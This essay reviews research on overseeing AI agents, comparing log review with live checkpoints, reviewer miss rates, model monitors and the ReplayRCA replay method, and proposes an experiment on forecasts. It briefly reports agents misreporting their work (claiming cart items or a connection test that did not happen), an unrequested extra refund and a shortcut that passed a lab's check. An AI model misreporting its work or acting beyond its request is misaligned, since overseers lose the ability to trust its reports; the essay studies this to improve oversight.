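Sometimes only the full record reveals a mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's work. The same shortcut could easily have given a wrong answer on other data.

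Reviewers can also check a random sample of tickets. If the shop handles 1,000 tickets a week and the agent makes a mistake on 2% of them, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The sample also lets the shop estimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

One finding can prevent many later mistakes if the shop turns it into a rule. Before using the rule, the shop can test it on old logs and count how many mistakes and how many valid refunds it would have stopped.

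Logs also let an organisation show a customer, a court or a regulator what its agent did. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices.

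### How to review a run

On the shop's refund ticket, a review might go like this:

1. **Start from the outcome.** The customer asked for one refund, and the accounts show two. The reviewer takes this from the accounts, because the agent's self-report gave no amounts or order numbers.
2. **Find the consequential decisions.** These are choices that affected the result and that nobody had settled for the agent. Here, the main one was to refund order 1017.
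3. **Tie each claim to the call that supports it.** The agent claimed to have sent a confirmation, and the log contains the e-mail. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use a strict rule for this step: a tool call without a confirmed result proves only that the agent tried. A refund request with no reply from the payment system doesn't show that the customer got the money.
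4. **Locate the earliest point where a change would have helped.** Here, that was when the order list came back, before either refund.
5. **Feed the finding back into the checkpoints.** The shop could hold any refund that doesn't match the accepted plan.

A later checkpoint is sometimes better than the earliest possible one. Suppose 40 of the last 1,000 tickets came from customers with two late orders and one complaint, and the agent made an extra refund on three of them. A checkpoint after the order lookup would stop 40 runs to prevent three mistakes. A rule that holds only unplanned refunds would stop those three runs and perhaps a few others, still before any money moved. Reviewers can easily overlook this because an early warning sign looks much clearer once they know what happened next.

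### How often people miss errors in an agent's record

People are worse at reviewing a finished run from its log than the advantages might suggest. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. On another task, the agent's record listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Many participants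 looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only if something seemed wrong.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

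Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible series of steps without showing that the agent carried out one of them badly. People in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju trusted flawed plans for much the same reason.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer. They used the new interface for four answers and a version of the existing one for the other four.

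| | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people missed, but its averages imply that they missed just as many with the new interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting correct answers. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain.

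The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. Developers of such displays should base the marks on tool call results wherever possible.

### Why confident reviewers miss silent defects

The five-minute limit removed one of the main advantages of reviewing afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let people decide when they had checked enough. Each of the 36 participants had six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants reviewed the code itself instead of a log, and they could run it, test it and question the agent.

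They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones.

Time was a better sign of whether people had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent on the fix. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they fixed the defect (62% compared with 43%), so counting clicks and commands would be a poor way to judge how carefully someone reviewed.

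Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the reviews broke down:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.

The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code, without considering what could be wrong. In one task, the agent had to calculate a member's balance, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example didn't reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. This suggests that people reviewing a log should list the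 decisions that could have gone wrong before they look for evidence.

After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose more useful checks and interpreted them better. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

Reviewers may also become less careful after seeing good work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, it matters for sampling, because most of the runs a reviewer reads will be fine.

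Sampling also becomes much less informative when reviewers miss mistakes. If the true error rate were 2% and the shop's reviewers recognised 39% of mistakes, a sample of 50 tickets would turn up at least one only about a third of the time, instead of 64%, and the error rate would look like 0.8%. The shop's reviewers may recognise a different share, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The shop could measure its reviewers' rate by adding a few runs with known mistakes to each sample.

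These defects also show that knowing a run's outcome doesn't always help a reviewer. If a mistake leaves no visible sign, the reviewer, like an overseer at a checkpoint, doesn't know there is anything to find.

### Using a model to find hidden decisions

A second model can read far more logs than a person can. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test how well models find decisions that users should have known about. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The model sees the log only up to the objection and must name the decision that the agent should have checked with the user, citing the evidence for it. In the other two parts, the model compares a program with its written requirements, looking for rules that the requirements leave out or behaviour that contradicts them.

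Sun and colleagues also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to organise the evidence. For a log, an ordinary program puts each user request together with the agent's actions and what it told the user, groups these by task, and keeps references to the original entries. In the shop example, the complaint about order 1042 would appear next to both refunds and the agent's closing message. The model then reads this version instead of the original log.

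Averaged over eight models, the scores out of 1 were:

| What the model had to do | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision the user should have confirmed | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Cite correct evidence for that decision | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Identify rules missing from the requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Find the code that contradicts the requirements | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Explain how that code's behaviour differs | 0.41 | 0.44 |

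Organising the evidence helped the models most with finding the right place in the code, and much less with understanding what was wrong there. On the real sessions, it raised scores by about five points out of 100. In all the remaining failures of three models on those sessions, the model had the necessary evidence but failed to identify the decision properly. The models ran with little or no reasoning before they answered, so they might do better with more.

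Every session in the main test contained a decision worth raising, and the models had this information, so Sun and colleagues also tested three models on 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that had one and 16% of those that didn't, compared with 46% and 36% when it read the original logs. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, so its flags were nearly useless for choosing which sessions to read.

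Suppose 10 of every 100 runs contain a decision the user should know about. At GLM-5.3's rates, the model would flag about 5 of those 10 runs and about 14 of the other 90. A reviewer who read only the flagged runs would read about a fifth of all runs and could catch about half of these decisions.

Review can also happen before the agent reports its results. Sun and colleagues added their method to Codex so that the agent had to check its own work at certain points, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent had to choose the best version of a classifier. Without the review, it chose the highest-scoring version, which got 90 of 120 test cases right, compared with 86 for the original. With the review, it discovered that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the test cases, told the user, and kept the original.

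In another task, the agent without the review reported that it had tested a connection to an outside service, although the test had only reused a stored response. With the review, it reported that the live connection was still untested. The researchers ran each task only once with the review and once without it, so these examples illustrate what can happen but don't measure how often the review helps.

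### What the organisation has to provide

Even a complete log can be hard to use. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A log may also not show why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint, and the agent's explanation may be wrong.

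Some organisations may have no log to review, since logging was uncommon in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues. Others may buy their agent from a vendor and find that the vendor keeps the records. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations secure guaranteed access to the logs of any incident, rules on how long the vendor keeps them, and a right to an independent review. They also recommend defining in advance what counts as an incident, and including cases like the fruit flies, where the agent used the wrong method.

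Reviewers need suitable expertise and enough time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Knowing the work may therefore matter more than knowing the tool, so the shop's best reviewer may be someone who has handled refunds for years.

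Passi and Singh also want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or make it redo the work. Without that authority, people can take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent. These recommendations come mainly from fieldwork in one laboratory, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow them catch more mistakes. But the shop's reviewer needs the authority to change the refund rules after finding the second refund, because otherwise the agent may make the same mistake for the next customer with two late orders.

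## Testing whether foresight leads to better interventions than log review

Overseers miss mistakes both at checkpoints and in finished logs. A developer choosing whether to invest in foresight or review would want to know which leads to better results on the same runs, but there is little direct evidence yet. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had AI models correct the same failed runs both live and afterwards. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for people to oversee an agent.

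### What counts as a better intervention

Foresight could improve interventions in three ways, which are easy to mix up:

- **Fewer errors arise.** After the order lookup, the shop's supervisor tells the agent to leave order 1017 alone, and the agent never proposes the second refund.
- **The overseer catches more errors.** The agent proposes the second refund, and the supervisor recognises it as a mistake.
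- **Correction comes earlier or costs less.** The supervisor would have found the mistake anyway, but now finds it before the money moves, or in one minute instead of ten.

An overseer can also avoid errors without finishing the task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised web agents on sites with dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when they supervised the agent, largely because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. As with guardrails, a test has to count finished tasks as well as avoided errors.

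### What a fair test needs

Researchers who compare live oversight with log review have to use the same runs for both, or one group may get easier tickets. They also need to use the same overseers in both roles or assign people to roles at random, because people's skills differ as much as they did in the study of silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues.

The test should include successful runs, and overseers shouldn't know which runs will fail. If every run fails, an overseer can intervene every time without judging anything. Successful runs also contain many errors that look like reasons to step in. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents and found that in 71% of the successful runs, the agent had made at least one error and recovered from it.

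Agents can fix their own errors, which makes it hard to tell how much an intervention helped. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. An overseer who steps in after an error may therefore get credit for a fix the agent would have made anyway. Agents fixed 55% of errors on the desktop tasks and 33% on the web tasks, so researchers have to measure recovery on the runs they use instead of assuming a standard rate.

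The score should penalize false alarms, since each one takes time and can derail a good run. It should also depend on how the run ends. Many tests instead measure whether the overseer picks the step that was labeled decisive beforehand. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always picks the last step matches such labels 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. On failures where a replay can confirm which step was decisive, the rule does little better than chance.

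### How ReplayRCA scores an intervention

ReplayRCA meets most of these requirements, with AI models as the overseers. Its agents work in a simulated back office for an online shop. In a typical task, the agent must calculate what a customer is owed for late deliveries. One of the policies it finds is out of date, and an easily missed memo changes some of the promised dates. An automatic check then compares the shop's final state with the correct one, to the cent.

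To score a correction, the software goes through four steps:

1. **Restore:** it rebuilds the shop's exact state before the chosen step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the original.
2. **Replace:** it carries out the overseer's action instead of the agent's.
3. **Continue:** the same agent finishes the task alone. The software repeats this five times, because the agent's choices vary.
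4. **Subtract a placebo:** it returns to the same step, carries out the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue another five times.

The score is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the agent succeeds four times out of five after the replacement and once out of five after its original action, causal repair is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. The placebo matters because an agent sometimes does better on a second try. Failed runs restarted at a random step, without any correction, succeeded 27.7% of the time.

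The overseer can't send the agent advice. The software discards the reason given for an action and shortens other free text, so the overseer can correct the agent only through the action itself.

Canale and Soulis used this method for two kinds of oversight:

| | Review afterwards | Live oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The whole run | The run so far and the pending action |
| What it knows about the outcome | That the run failed, but not why | Nothing |
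| Where it can act | At any step | Before a refund, cancellation, e-mail or stock change, or before the agent closes the task |
| How many actions it can replace | One | At most one |
| Runs | 62 failures | The same 62 failures and 25 successes |
| Charge for intervening | None | 5 points |

The researchers kept only runs with a stable outcome. A failed run qualified only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. Failed runs averaged 66 steps. Runs averaged 17 checkpoints, but the live overseers made only about 9 to 11 decisions per run because they made no more after intervening.

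### Repairing the same failures afterwards and live

Four models did both jobs on the 62 failing runs. These are their causal repair scores, before any charge for intervening:

| Model | Review afterwards | Live oversight | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 | −23 to −5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 | −14 to +6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 | −10 to +7 |
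| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 | −8 to +14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly better at repairing failures afterwards. The test detected no difference for the other three models, but the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a gap of several points in either direction.

GPT-6.1 Sol was at a disadvantage in live oversight because it didn't know how the run would end and could act only before irreversible actions. The restriction on when it could act doesn't seem to explain the gap. When it reviewed runs afterwards, 90% of its corrections were at steps where it could also have acted live, and those corrections scored 48.2.

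GPT-6.1 Sol intervened live in all 62 failing runs, but 81% of the time it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The other live overseers did this 41% to 48% of the time. In 40% of the runs, GPT-6.1 Sol also intervened at an earlier step than the one it chose in its own later review. An agent that has just read the right policy still has to apply it, and may make the same mistake later. Intervening earlier is therefore of little use if the correction doesn't last.

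A fifth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did only the live job. The results for all 87 live runs were:

| Live overseer | Failing runs with an intervention | Successful runs with an intervention | Net score per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
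| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five models intervened in nearly every failing run, so their scores differ mainly because some chose better corrections. False alarms did little harm in this environment because overseers mostly replaced a refund or e-mail with one of their own, and the agent still completed the task. The main downside was the 5-point penalty, which the researchers chose. The models ranked in the same order with any penalty from 0 to 20 points.

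The mix of runs affects the net score much more. In this test, 71% of the live runs were heading for failure, far more than a shop would accept from its agent. If only 20 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, then at the rates in the test GPT-6.1 Sol would gain 30.6 − 5 = 25.6 points on each failing run, or 512 points in total. It would also interrupt 12% of the 980 good runs, or about 118, losing 588 points. Its oversight would therefore do slightly more harm than good. It would break even at a failure rate of about 2.3%, but these figures rest on only three false alarms, so the true break-even point could be quite different.

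### One refund case, thirteen corrections

Canale and Soulis had 13 models review failed runs. The case the models disagreed on most shows why it helps to score outcomes. A customer had asked for compensation for late deliveries. In steps 39 to 42 of a 44-step run, the agent issued refunds of €134.10, €26.55, €26.97 and €2.66. It then e-mailed the customer and closed the task. The refunds were right, but the run failed because the e-mail was incomplete.

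| Correction | Number of models | Successes after the correction | Successes after the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up order O-53716 at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up order O-13801 at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
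| Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last correction came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with the best live score. It changed a refund that was already correct, so the agent could no longer succeed. Without that change, restarting at step 42 worked three times out of five, because the agent then wrote a new e-mail.

A test that compared steps would count step 42 as a near miss for step 43, although correcting the run at one of these steps fixed it and correcting it at the other ruined it. The test would also mark both lookups at step 34 as wrong, although one of them worked three times out of five.

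### What a real auditor can't do

ReplayRCA's scores for after-the-fact review overstate what log review can achieve, because the software restores an earlier state before it applies the correction. A reviewer who finds the shop's second refund can't go back to before it was issued. The scores therefore measure how well a model diagnoses a failure, but not how much of the damage the shop could still undo.

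As a rough calculation, suppose a live repair prevents the whole loss, while an auditor with the same diagnosis recovers only part of it. GPT-6.1 Sol would have to recover at least 68% of the loss as an auditor (30.6 / 45.2) to do as much good as it does overseeing live. The threshold is 89% for GPT-6 Luna and 97% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Haiku 5.5 would do less good as an auditor even if it recovered the whole loss. This calculation leaves out the disruption from interrupting the agent, but it suggests that even a model that is much better at explaining failures may do more good live when actions are hard to undo.

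The reviewing models also had the advantage of knowing that each run had failed, which an auditor often has to discover first. But the score doesn't measure how much review helps a shop prevent later mistakes by turning findings into rules.

The test also provides little evidence about forecasts, because the live overseers saw the pending action and everything before it but received no prediction of the agent's next calls. A forecast might have shown GPT-6.1 Sol that the agent would make its mistake several steps later, allowing the overseer to wait for a better moment. It might also have encouraged the overseer to step in even earlier.

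All the overseers were models, which don't skim out of boredom as people do. The agents were small models in one simulated shop, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. The diagnoses also varied between attempts. When GPT-6 Luna reviewed all the failures again, it chose the same step in only 74% of them.

### Four oversight strategies tested with people

Chen and colleagues studied 48 people overseeing agents that operate a computer in a live web environment. They compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

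Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't help people as much with correcting such an action once it was visible. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered a problem more reliably than it affected whether they could fix it.

Plans may help with correction more than this result suggests, because people can correct only the problems that still occur, and plans may have prevented the easiest ones. Suppose that in 100 runs without a plan, the agent takes 40 problematic actions and people correct 20 of them. In 100 runs with a plan, it takes 20 and people correct 8. The correction rate falls from 50% to 40%, but the number of uncorrected problems also falls, from 20 to 12. Researchers should therefore report uncorrected problems per run as well as the correction rate.

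Chen and colleagues' participants also said that whether they intervened depended partly on whether they could tell, during the run, that a risky moment needed their judgement. Having a stop button or an edit box wasn't enough. A plan the user accepted ten minutes earlier may do little to help them recognise such a moment.

Displays can also compete for attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. A forecast would add more to read, so it would probably work better at a checkpoint, where the agent waits.

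No strategy was best on all of the participants' own ratings. The clearest differences were in how much people trusted the agent, and these depended on the situation. Because the study measured interventions during the run, it doesn't show whether the same people would have done better or worse with a finished log.

### The evidence for each benefit

Sorting the results by benefit shows where the evidence is thin:

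| Study | Fewer errors arise | More errors caught | Earlier or cheaper correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies | No equally strong gain in correcting visible problems | Not tested |
| Canale and Soulis | Not tested separately | Live models intervened in 59 to 62 of 62 failing runs | One of four models repaired fewer failures live |
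| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | Not tested | People avoided more tricks, often by ending the task | Not tested |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Not tested | No more wrong answers caught with a better display of the record | People found errors faster |
| Zhou and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Checks during the run shortened tasks by about 14% |

The best evidence that foresight prevents errors comes from studies of plans. In studies of plan modes, early questions brought out requirements sooner, though users often accepted flawed plans. The evidence that foresight helps overseers catch errors is mixed. In the chemical plant experiments, for example, operators who saw forecasts of alarms diagnosed problems faster but no more accurately.

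Earlier correction looks most valuable in long runs, but overseers may have little time to make it. Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of 1,184 failed coding runs: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. Half of the decisive errors had happened by step 7, half of the runs were past recovery by about step 12, and half of the visible signs had appeared by about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return in the same run was only one step.

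A person who waits for a visible sign of trouble will usually intervene too late, and an automatic monitor was usually too late as well. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had passed the point of no return. It flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point, though when it judged that a run was past recovery, it was usually right.

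The monitor detected 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. The improvement was largest for errors in which the agent ignored a requirement, where detection rose from 3% to 22%. A forecast display should therefore show the user's request next to the predicted calls, so that the overseer can compare them.

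These findings may understate how much human intervention can help. The point of no return marks where these agents stopped recovering by themselves, and an overseer might still have corrected some of the runs after that. In 44% of the failed runs, at least three steps separated the decisive error from the point of no return, which would be enough time for a warning at a checkpoint. The agents were based on models from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often.

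### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared human overseers who see a forecast with human overseers who see only the pending action or the finished log. ReplayRCA's method makes such an experiment practical. Researchers could record a set of refund runs in a simulated shop, then show them to people in four conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer sees | When the overseer can act | Runs per person | Runs with a mistake |
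|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log review | The request and the full log | After the run | 9 | 3 |
| Pending action only | The request, the log so far and the pending action | At each checkpoint | 9 | 3 |
| Pending action and correct forecast | The same, plus the next three calls and their effects | At the same checkpoints | 12 | 4 |
| Pending action and wrong forecast | The same display with false predictions | At the same checkpoints | 6 | 2 |

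Researchers know what the agent did next in a recorded run, so they can show overseers a correct forecast without building a forecaster. If overseers didn't intervene better with this best-case forecast than with log review, there would be little point in developing a more accurate forecaster.

All three live conditions need the same checkpoints. If only the forecast condition had a stop after the order lookup, any benefit might come from the extra stop. People in every live condition should also see the log so far, since seeing it can help by itself.

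On the ticket with the second refund, the correct forecast after the order lookup would be a $60 refund, an $85 refund and an e-mail. A wrong forecast would omit the $85 refund, falsely reassuring the supervisor. On a good run, a wrong forecast would include a harmful call that the agent was not going to make. The experiment could then measure both the mistakes people miss and the false alarms they raise when they rely on a wrong forecast.

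Wrong forecasts should appear at random among the correct ones. If they came in one block, people might notice and ignore the remaining forecasts. With 12 correct forecasts and 6 wrong ones, the display would be right two-thirds of the time, similar to the accuracy of the trained forecasters in recent research. People should know that forecasts can be wrong, but not which ones are.

Each participant would work in every condition, in random order, and never see the same run twice. Across participants, every run would appear in every condition. As in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some mistakes should cause a visible failure and others should leave no sign.

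When a live overseer intervenes, the software would restore the simulation to that point, apply the correction and run the agent from there several times. It would then subtract the placebo's effect, as ReplayRCA does. The software would not restore an earlier point for log reviewers. They could send the customer an apology, ask for money back or correct a record, and the researchers would score the state of the shop after those repairs. The simulation would need a realistic rule for how often customers return money.

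The main outcome should be the average loss per run, which is the damage that remains plus the cost of the overseer's time, the repairs and the delay. The researchers would also need separate measures to find out where any benefit came from:

| Outcome measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Faulty runs in which the agent never proposes the harmful action | Whether fewer errors arise |
| Mistakes that the overseer correctly identifies | Whether people catch more errors |
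| Runs that end correctly, compared with the placebo | Whether the corrections work |
| Steps between the intervention and the harmful action | Whether correction comes earlier |
| Minutes of the overseer's time, and money spent on repairs | Whether correction costs less |
| Interventions in good runs, and good runs that then fail | The harm from false alarms |
| Confidence in each judgement, and whether the person checked the relevant evidence | Whether people can tell how good their oversight is |

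Comparing people who review logs with people who see the pending action would show the benefit of acting before harm happens. Comparing people who see only the pending action with people who also see a correct forecast would show the value of foresight. Giving some people wrong forecasts would show how much they rely on the predictions. If people did equally well with correct and wrong forecasts, any benefit from the forecasts would probably come from watching the screen more closely.

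Such an experiment would have to be larger than most studies of agent oversight. Suppose people correct 40% of mistakes when they see the pending action alone, and 55% when they also see a forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 faulty runs in each condition. Each person would see only two faulty runs with a wrong forecast, so filling that condition would take 85 people. This estimate treats every run as independent, but one person's answers are likely to resemble each other, so a pilot study would have to refine it. At five minutes per run, each person would work for about three hours, probably in two sessions.

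A third of the runs would contain a mistake, because at realistic failure rates people would need to watch hundreds of runs to see a few mistakes. The researchers should then recalculate the average loss for realistic rates, since a display that helps when a third of runs go wrong may do more harm than good when 2% do. People may also be less alert when mistakes are rare, and recalculating can't correct for that. A business could check the results in normal use by randomly choosing which display its overseers see on each run and comparing the outcomes, much as Sawarni and colleagues did with model reviewers.

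The experiment should also measure any longer-term benefit of log review, because log reviewers might leave more damage on the runs they review and still save the shop more money over the following month. After each block, participants could write one rule for future runs, such as holding any refund for an order that the customer didn't mention. The researchers would apply each rule to several hundred new tickets, then count the mistakes it prevented and the good refunds it delayed.
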